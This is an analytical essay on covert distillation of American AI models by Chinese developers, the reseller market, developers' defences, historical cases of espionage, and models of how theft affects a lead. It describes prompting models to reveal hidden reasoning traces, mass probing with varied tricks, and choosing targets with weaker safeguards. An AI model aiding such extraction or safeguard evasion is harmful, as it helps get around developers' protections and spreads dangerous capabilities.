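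For each token the teacher wrote, a computer calculates an error of −ln p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. The error is 2.3 if the student gave it a 10 per cent chance, and 0.7 if it gave 50 per cent. The computer then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error, as it would with ordinary text. A company that distils its own model can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Customers usually see only the token the teacher chose, so they need more examples to teach the student the same thing.

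Developers can also use the teacher model to write practice tasks or check the student model's work, as Interconnects' *The distillation panic* explains. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in this way.

Distillation is good at passing on formats, a style of reasoning and skill at the kinds of task in the sample, but worse at passing on what the sample leaves out. If none of the million problems involves a rare programming language, the student gets little direct help with it. The student also can't learn from a million answers all the facts that its teacher learned from trillions of words, though it may copy the teacher's confident tone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that the student's abilities also depend on how much computing power is available to train it.

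Distillation seems to transfer reasoning more widely than facts. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic says distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, and a rival has little reason to keep refusals in its training data. The teacher's answers don't reveal how the developer built it, so distillation helps a rival less with later models than stolen research would.

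Rivals particularly want the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It includes abandoned approaches and corrections that the final answer leaves out, so OpenAI gives customers only summaries. OpenAI tested how much the full trace helps in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that student models trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. Both groups learned from the teacher model, so the experiment measures the benefit of seeing the full reasoning, not the total benefit of distillation.

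### Six companies and a grey market

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad). In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

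Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so these companies bought access through resellers. The resellers run "transfer stations", which pass a customer's requests to the American developer and hide where they came from. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the supply chain behind them. Some suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents, and agents travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person.

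Most of the customers Uren describes, such as students, professors and programmers, just want to use the models. They may pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because resellers collect free sign-up credits and split one subscription among several people. Resellers also sell records of their customers' exchanges with the models to AI developers. A developer that buys these records can distil a model without sending it any prompts.

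The price is low for a company trying to catch up. The largest campaign Anthropic has disclosed involved 151 million exchanges. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $25, the answers would cost about $7.5 million at full price, or between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the discounts Uren reports. The true cost could be several times higher, because developers also charge for the text a customer sends, which can be long in programming tasks.

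### The developers' counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, all for 2026. Each daily average below is a total divided by the number of days in the period, assuming that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | – |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | – |
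| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | – |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
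| September | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The three campaigns in the February disclosure used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Uren reports that the June figure for Alibaba, from a letter to American lawmakers, was more than 25,000. The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added.

Not every exchange produces a new training example. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, but says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. It is also hard to tell which company sent a request when several share a reseller. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

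Some of the traffic came from people who didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and kept at least some for training. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage to what looked like a Chinese model. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same and exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

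OpenAI has disclosed fewer numbers. In a statement quoted by Just Security, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models automatically and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI describes an operation that had been extracting hidden reasoning since early July. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

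### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The agencies cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop AI. But the size of a campaign shows how much effort a company put in, not how much its model improved. A model's main training uses trillions of tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be a small fraction. They could still matter a great deal in post-training, which uses far fewer examples, so distillation could be central to that stage without being central to the rest of a developer's work.

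The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Eight of the twelve came out after both releases, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4. Three of those eight (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period.

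DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions and given the wrong end date. In that case the list could be accurate, but most of it would be irrelevant to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough to have contributed to the original R1.

The entries for Moonshot raise similar doubts. They include GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Uren notes that American export controls on Fable 5 ended only on 30 June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot would have had to collect the data before the controls began, get around them, or collect and use it within weeks of their end. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected targeted its Opus models. The agencies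 may have evidence they can't publish, but readers can't check the claim without it.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) highlights the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek had said in its technical report that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

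DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation, telling the reviewers of its 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It accepted that text collected from the web would include some AI-written material. Its denial doesn't cover the 2026 campaigns. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September findings, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

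No public estimate settles how much distillation contributes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its role in China's AI industry as a whole. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and only the companies could do that. Even they might struggle to give a single figure, according to Interconnects, because a developer could use GPT to write a first batch of examples, train a small specialised model on them, and then use that model to process data for a larger one. It would then be hard to tell how much GPT had contributed to the larger model.

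The companies' behaviour suggests they find distillation useful. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. But if a campaign costs only a few million dollars, even a modest improvement would justify it.

CNAS (2026) takes the more worried view that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may begin to speed up AI research. Anthropic argued in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports chip export controls, which their success might otherwise seem to discredit. It says its own research found large gains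 from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, which is relevant evidence, but its report gives no figures.

There is also reason to doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress. Companies worldwide can buy answers from Claude and GPT, many more easily than Chinese companies can, yet very few have produced a model as strong as Kimi K3. Those that did must also have had good researchers, a strong model to start from and plenty of computing power. Distillation probably helps such companies most with skills that are expensive to teach in other ways, such as completing long programming tasks.

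### Is it theft?

Fortune describes a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Even the accusers call distillation a legitimate technique, and Anthropic says leading developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The accusers object to companies distilling models covertly and without permission.

Those who call this copying theft point to the methods. Anthropic says that resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and use digital keys stolen from other customers. That is fraud whatever the buyer does with the answers. The case is weaker when a company pays for an ordinary account and then breaks a contract term against training competing models, because the developer chose to send the answers and was paid for them. Some critics also find the complaint hypocritical, because American developers trained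 their own models on other people's writing, often without asking.

The frontrunner's lead depends less on how the law classifies distillation than on what a rival gains from it. A rival that distils a model gets something less valuable than the weights, but it can repeat the process with each new release without breaking into the developer's network.

### Defences and who pays for them

Developers look for signs of distillation in how accounts use a model. A single request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged more than 800 exchanges per account per day. Resellers make such patterns harder to see by mixing distillation requests with ordinary ones, and one network Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

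OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, along with the networks they belong to, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese article about the November report. Mistakes are hard to avoid at that scale. Suppose 10,000 of a developer's 10 million accounts are used for distillation. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag 9,000 distillation accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Stricter identity checks also burden honest customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters often posed as them.

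Developers have struggled to keep their models' reasoning hidden. A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so developers let customers' software pass it back in a form customers can't read. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn this hidden reasoning back into readable text. In August 2026, researchers showed that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared a weakness of this kind. OpenAI added protections, but the security company Xint found that they didn't cover a feature that condenses long conversations. OpenAI fixed the gap on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000 (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Xint recovered hidden reasoning but did not report training a model on it.

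OpenAI's defences have since improved. O'Shei reports that in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. A persistent attacker may still get through. Anthropic watched one company send more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, and then use the few that worked in a much larger campaign. If each of twelve thousand requests had a 0.2 per cent chance of success, about 24 would work, and the attacker could keep using those tricks until the developer noticed.

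When developers hide a model's reasoning, honest customers lose access to it too. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise AI agents, because the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A summary may leave that sign out. Under OpenAI's new rules, a customer who edits an earlier message also loses the reasoning that followed it, even if the edit was only meant to correct a mistake.

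As a third defence, the agencies recommend that developers who suspect distillation subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training. This could make the rival's whole dataset unreliable, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also say Chinese companies already check the quality of the data they collect to spot such countermeasures. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) notes that the best earlier methods significantly weakened the original model as well as the copy, and proposes rewriting the reasoning traces instead. Developers can also hide a statistical watermark in their models' answers and look for it in a suspected copy. But most such watermarks produce enough false alarms that an accused company can deny copying.

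One developer's defences may lead a rival to copy another developer's model instead. Zhipu first tried to distil cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they detect. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is sold to the general public.

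## What does a thief need in order to use what was stolen?

A thief needs skill, equipment and time to turn stolen knowledge into a working capability, a step called absorption. The Soviet Union saved about two or three years by stealing the design of the atomic bomb, but it still needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to build one. Some AI secrets are much easier to use. A thief could probably run stolen model weights within days, while a stolen training method might need months of testing.

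### Stolen plans for a stealth fighter

Chinese hackers broke into the Pentagon's servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also obtained a stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies. China's J-20 fighter entered service in 2017, after about twenty years of work. Yet Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that it was still inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service in 2005.

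Countries used to copy leading weapons more quickly. Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought within three to five years of its commissioning in 1906, even though Germany had little more than a decade's experience of building warships and its navy had ignored early reports of the design.

Gilli and Gilli explain the difference by the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts can interfere with each other, so an aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs that might clash, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Engineers call making all the parts work together systems integration, and a thief who has stolen the drawings still has to do it. Three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft easier to see on radar.

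The thief also needs the right industrial base. In the early twentieth century, car makers could switch to building aircraft with the factories and skills they already had, but modern weapons need specialised laboratories, test sites and machine tools. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them.

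Some of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people have it but haven't written it down, and perhaps couldn't. In the 1990s the US Navy found it could no longer make Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because few records existed and most of the staff who knew the process had left. Recovering the method took about ten years. Gilli and Gilli put the cost at more than $90 million in their article and at $69 million in *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, published in The Washington Post. Such knowledge is also spread across large teams. More than 6,000 engineers worked on America's F-35 fighter, so one defector could have explained only a fraction of it.

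Theft alone was not enough to produce the J-20, but it is unclear from this case how much it helped. China's earlier experience was mostly with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, and without the stolen data its fighter might have taken thirty years. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China saved 14 to 20 per cent on the cost of each aircraft. But the prices they quote, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 per cent. Their evidence stops in early 2019, when China was still struggling to build a suitable engine.

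According to a *Washington Post* article, stolen data helps most when the thief is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. East Germany's spy records support this.

### What East Germany gained from spying

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses this database to measure what the spying was worth. A working paper with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) describes the records in more detail. The records list 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with keywords such as "microcomputer" or "metallurgy", which Glitz and Meyersson used to match 151,627 of the items to 16 industries.

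For each industry, they compared productivity in West and East Germany, measured as the output from a given amount of labour and equipment. They then tested whether the gap narrowed faster over three years in industries that had just received more stolen information relative to their output. They accounted for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries at once, the initial gap, and patent applications, which stood in for each country's own research.

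The Stasi might have sent spies to industries where the gap was about to change anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson looked only at changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably hadn't planned, such as those after a productive informant stopped reporting. The estimated effect became larger, though the difference could have been due to chance. They also repeated the test on 18 other developed countries, which hadn't received the information, and found no similar effect across the group.

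They concluded that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Spying therefore raised relative productivity by about 15 per cent, a gain worth roughly €10 billion a year according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). But East Germany remained far behind. The 2017 paper put its productivity at about 35 per cent of West Germany's in 1989, so by the later estimate it would have been about 30 per cent without the spies. The 2017 paper found an effect only about half as large, so the evidence that spying helped is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped.

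Of the items they graded, Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8 per cent "very valuable", but these had by far the largest effect on productivity and accounted for most of the gain. Items rated low in value also seemed to help, while those rated average did not, so the grades were an imperfect guide to how useful an item would be.

Espionage worked best where East Germany's productivity was already close to the West's. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, the estimated effect was six times as large as in the third quarter. In the quarter with the largest gaps, it was too small to distinguish from zero. An industry that nearly matched its rival probably had engineers who could understand what the spies sent and factories that could use it.

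East German industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, and the 2017 simulations suggest that this decline in the country's own research cancelled roughly a quarter of the benefit. OODA Loop reprints a comment by Meyersson that espionage is "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

East Germany fell further behind West Germany in computing, even though the sector was the Stasi's main target, with about 100,000 items. West Germany's productivity in the sector rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in 2017 that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage. Spies supplied technology for a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, but the historian Kristie Macrakis argues that East German espionage reached its limit with advanced chips. According to Georgia Tech, she considers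 the whole programme ultimately a failure.

The Stasi may also have misunderstood some of what it collected. Zatlin argues in *Out of Sight* that the agency wasted time and resources because it separated observing from interpreting. A thief who steals a million files from an AI developer would also have to decide which few of them matter.

### Two or three years saved on the bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team that joined the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of a book by the historian David Holloway, gives 1951 or 1952 as the best estimate for a Soviet bomb without espionage. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that espionage saved about two years.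 By these estimates, theft cut the Soviet delay from six or seven years to four.

Soviet scientists could use the stolen information because they were already good at nuclear physics. By 1941, two of them had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the spies, only more slowly. They later developed the hydrogen bomb independently.

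Suspicion and secrecy limited what the Soviet bomb project gained from stolen documents. A British report showing that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The country was fighting off a German invasion, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work, later received the stolen documents but couldn't tell most colleagues where the ideas came from. They had to repeat much of the work to justify results he already knew. An AI company that received stolen secrets from a spy agency might also have to hide the source from its own researchers.

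Materials took even more effort, and no document could replace them. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

A leading Chinese AI developer today resembles the Soviet physicists in both respects. It has skilled researchers and models only months behind the best, so it should be able to understand much of what it steals, but it is short of chips.

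### Running stolen weights

Model weights are an exception to much of Gilli and Gilli's argument. Unlike the plans for a fighter, which still has to be built, a weights file is the finished model, and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost. The thief doesn't need to know how the developer trained it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observe in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that publishing a model's weights lets others avoid the cost of training. A thief who steals the weights avoids that cost too.

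The thief needs the program that applies the weights. If it isn't among the stolen files, a good engineer could probably rebuild it, because the way the weights are arranged reveals much of the model's design. If the stolen files are still encrypted, the thief also needs the key to use them.

A thief mainly needs chips with enough memory. Ten chips with 141 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's H200, can hold a compact, 1.4-terabyte copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, with 10 gigabytes to spare. The model also needs memory for every task it is working on, so a thief would do better with two servers of eight chips each. These have about 2.3 terabytes in total, leaving 0.9 terabytes for the tasks. A copy stored at two bytes per weight would fill forty chips before any memory was set aside for tasks.

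Using the model widely takes far more. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that sixteen chips can handle 100 tasks at once.

| What the thief does with the model | Tasks at the same time | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Studies it, or runs a small team of hacking agents | 100 | 16 |
| Runs 10,000 agents on AI research | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Sells it to 10 million people, 2 per cent of whom are using it at any moment | 200,000 | 32,000 |

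The middle figure may be too low, because research agents work on long tasks that take up more memory, but the difference in scale is large whatever the exact numbers. Export controls are unlikely to keep sixteen chips from a determined state, and sixteen may be enough for an intelligence agency that wants to use the model for break-ins. A company that wants to sell the model needs so many chips that it may have to take them from its own projects.

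A thief with few chips can still distill the stolen model, which means training another model on its outputs. Unlike a customer, someone with the weights can see the model's full reasoning and the probability it gives to every possible token, which makes distillation more efficient. The developer also can't cut off the thief's access.

### Code, ideas and data

Source code is closer to the fighter plans. A program that trains a large model may depend on a particular kind of chip, on the network that connects thousands of them, and on other programs that the thief didn't take. Code that Google wrote for its own chips won't run unchanged on Nvidia's, and code tuned for Nvidia's won't run unchanged on Huawei's. Engineers can adapt it, but the parts that make it fast are often the most closely tied to the hardware, so a thief may get more from reading the code than from running it.

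Stolen material can reveal research ideas, which are easy to copy but take a lot of computing power to test. A technique that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may work only alongside other techniques that the thief doesn't know about. Suppose a developer tested 100 ideas, each on 1,000 chips for a week, and ten of them worked. A thief who stole the results would have to confirm only those ten. That would take 10,000 chip-weeks instead of 100,000, but it would still occupy 1,000 chips for ten weeks.

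A thief who understood the stolen ideas perfectly would still need enough chips to use them. In Pilz and colleagues' model, money buys computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. Stolen ideas improve only the second step. If a leader has 400,000 chips and methods three times as efficient as those of a rival with 100,000, its effective advantage in computing is 12 to 1. If the rival steals all the methods and makes them work, the advantage falls to 4 to 1. Pilz and colleagues also caution that chips alone don't guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs need talented researchers.

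Stolen training data is easier to use. A worked example that a doctor wrote for one company's model can go straight into another's training set. AI developers pay experts to write down what they know, and once that knowledge is written down, it can be stolen. Practice tasks are harder to reuse if they rely on the owner's software to run them and mark the answers.

The times in this table are rough guesses for a capable AI developer that already has some chips.

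| Asset | What the thief still needs | What could cause delay | Time until it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Chips with enough memory and a program to run the model | Encryption, or too few chips for wide use | Days to weeks |
| Training data | A model to train and chips to train it on | Practice tasks tied to the owner's software | Weeks |
| Source code | Similar hardware and supporting programs, or engineers to adapt it | Missing components and unexplained choices | Weeks for a part, months for a whole system |
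| Algorithmic insights | Researchers and chips for experiments | Ideas that work only in combination or at certain sizes | Months |

### Could a stolen model supply the missing expertise?

Unlike a fighter's blueprints, an AI model might be able to explain the code stolen with it. It could trace what each part does, rewrite the code for different chips and suggest why an engineer chose a particular setting. If so, the thief would need fewer experts, and stolen code would get easier to use as models improved.

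Gilli and Gilli anticipated part of this in 2019, when they wrote that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. That was years before models could carry out long programming tasks, and it is no longer a safe assumption. In 2026 models found zero-days in widely used software and built working exploits for them, which requires understanding unfamiliar code in detail.

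The closest real cases are Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, for which Claude wrote the attack code, and Hugging Face's AI-assisted investigation of its own intrusion. Both show that a model can supply scarce skills to people who already know their field. Neither involved rebuilding another company's training system, which is a much larger job.

There has been no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, so direct evidence is lacking. A developer could still run a useful test by giving two groups of engineers the same unfamiliar training system, letting only one group use a strong model, and timing how long each takes to get the system working on different chips.

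AI research probably depends less on tacit knowledge than aircraft engineering does, since so much of it takes place on computers. Experiment records and internal messages may preserve the reasons for a decision, and a model can search them quickly. Software mistakes are also easier to recover from. An engineer can rerun a small training test the same afternoon, while China lost one of its fighter engines to an explosion during a ground test. But some problems appear only when thousands of chips work together for weeks, and the people who solved them may never have written down how. If so, a model can't find the solution in the stolen files, though it might work out a new one.

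The thief may not need a stolen model to make sense of stolen code. A rival can already use open-weight models for that, and the best of them are only months behind the closed ones. Stolen weights would add only that difference in capability, unless the developer had also trained the model on its own code and research notes. The model might then contain information about how the developer works that no public model has.

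## Does repeated theft shrink the lead over time?

Theft can keep a leader's advantage small, but a rival that only steals will stay behind, because it can copy only what the leader has already built. A simple calculation shows how the gap depends on how often the rival steals, what it takes and how much computing power it has. The numbers are round and illustrative, so the differences between cases are more informative than any single result.

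### Stolen weights

Suppose the leader makes one month of progress every month, while the rival makes r months' worth. The lead then grows by 1 − r months each month. If r is 0.7 and the rival starts six months behind, the lead after two years is 6 + 24 × 0.3 = 13.2 months. The six-month starting gap is close to the average lag of Chinese models, which was seven months according to Epoch AI.

These leads are measured in months of the leader's progress. The rival is slower, so the time it would need to reach the leader's current position is the lead divided by r. At r = 0.7, a lead of 13.2 months would take the rival nearly 19 months to cover.

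A rival that steals the leader's weights can continue from the stolen model. The leader keeps improving its own model meanwhile, so the theft reduces the lead to d, the number of months the rival takes to copy the stolen model and get it working. Starting up the model might take only days, but copying the file slowly enough to avoid notice could take months. The table assumes d is 3, and month 0 is when the rival first uses a stolen model.

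| Case | Lead at month 0 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 6 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| One theft; the rival improves the stolen model at its usual pace | 3 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| One theft; the rival can run the stolen model but not improve it | 3 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| A newly stolen model every 12 months | 3 | 6.6, then 3 | 6.6, then 3 |

One theft saves the rival three months. If the rival can build on the stolen model, it keeps that saving, but the lead still grows as fast as before. If it can only run the model, its own models overtake the stolen one after about four months, and the lead is then the same as if the theft had never happened.

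Yearly thefts hold the lead between 3 and 6.6 months for as long as they continue. Without theft, the lead would reach 24 months after five years. Stealing twice a year would lower the peak to 4.8 months, but the three-month delay would still keep the lead from dropping below 3 months. Cutting that delay to one month would help the rival more, because yearly thefts would then hold the lead between 1 and 4.6 months. A rival already less than 3 months behind gains nothing from a theft with a three-month delay.

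Some theft attempts also fail. If the thief tries once a year and succeeds half the time, successful thefts are two years apart on average, and the lead averages 10.2 months just before each attempt. If only a quarter of attempts succeed, that average rises to 17.4 months. A developer can therefore keep much of its lead without stopping every theft.

Distillation copies less of a model than stealing its weights does, but a rival can do it far more often. If distillation closed a fifth of the gap every three months (an invented figure), the lead would fall from six months to four within two years and eventually settle between 3.6 and 4.5 months. The average lead would then be slightly smaller than if the rival stole the weights once a year.

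### Stolen ideas

A stolen training method can change r itself, because the rival can use it in every later model. Suppose 60 per cent of the leader's progress comes from better algorithms and 40 per cent from more computing power. Without theft, the rival improves its algorithms at 0.7 of the leader's pace and gains from computing power at 0.5 of the leader's pace. Its overall pace is

r = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62.

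If the rival steals every idea as soon as the leader has it, and can use them all, its algorithms improve as fast as the leader's:

r = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

With theft, the lead grows by 0.20 months each month instead of 0.38, or about half as fast. Starting from six months, it reaches 10.8 months after two years instead of 15.1. At that point, the rival would need 13.5 months to reach the leader's current position, compared with 24.4 without theft. This difference is larger because theft both shortens the distance and makes the rival faster.

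The first theft could also bring a one-off gain, because the leader already has ideas that the rival lacks. If algorithms account for 60 per cent of the original six-month lead, stealing all of these ideas could save the rival up to 3.6 months. The rival would need time to test them and train a new model with them.

Pilz and colleagues explain why a leader can stay ahead even when everyone has the same ideas. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips and algorithms improved. Cheaper training has an "access effect", which lets people with little money build what only richer developers could build before. It also has a "performance effect", which gives anyone who still spends $1,000 a better model. A developer with more computing power gains more from the performance effect, so it can keep discovering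 new capabilities first.

Pilz and colleagues also observe that leading developers increasingly keep their advances secret, so new methods spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Theft can also spread the leader's methods, but it doesn't give the rival the leader's chips. The lead in the calculation therefore still grows, though more slowly.

Their analysis has an important exception for tasks with a ceiling, beyond which better models are hardly more useful. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements made little difference. If a leader reached such a ceiling with a six-month lead, a rival with r = 0.62 would catch up in about ten months without stealing anything. In direct contests such as financial trading, however, a small advantage can decide who wins, so even a three-month lead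 could be worth a great deal.

### How much progress comes from algorithms?

Theft of ideas affects only that 60 per cent of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale.

Ho and colleagues examined three families of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. Meta had trained the models within each family using the same recipe but different amounts of computing power, so the differences in their capability showed the effect of the extra computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year even if computing power had stayed constant, which is 54 per cent of the total annual gain. At that rate, the computing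 power needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The three families produced very different estimates, so algorithms could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 18 to 91 per cent of the total. The table shows how much this range matters if the rival's pace stays at 0.7 for algorithms and 0.5 for computing power.

| Share of progress from algorithms | Monthly growth of the lead, no theft | Monthly growth, all ideas stolen | Lead after 24 months, no theft | Lead after 24 months, all ideas stolen |
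|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 15.6 | 12.0 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.10 | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 13.7 | 7.2 |

More recent evidence favours the lower half of the table. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of informed guesses about the field in April, puts the share at perhaps 60 or 80 per cent. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a thief short of chips may also find it hard to develop new algorithms.

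Ideas and computing power are hard to separate, because some techniques that a thief could steal, such as reinforcement learning, also take a lot of computing power to use. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at predicting text after their main training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan uses these results to show how much reinforcement learning can add.

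Anthropic has not published which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that confidential details could speed up other developers. If that was the real reason, Anthropic believes its rivals could use its ideas.

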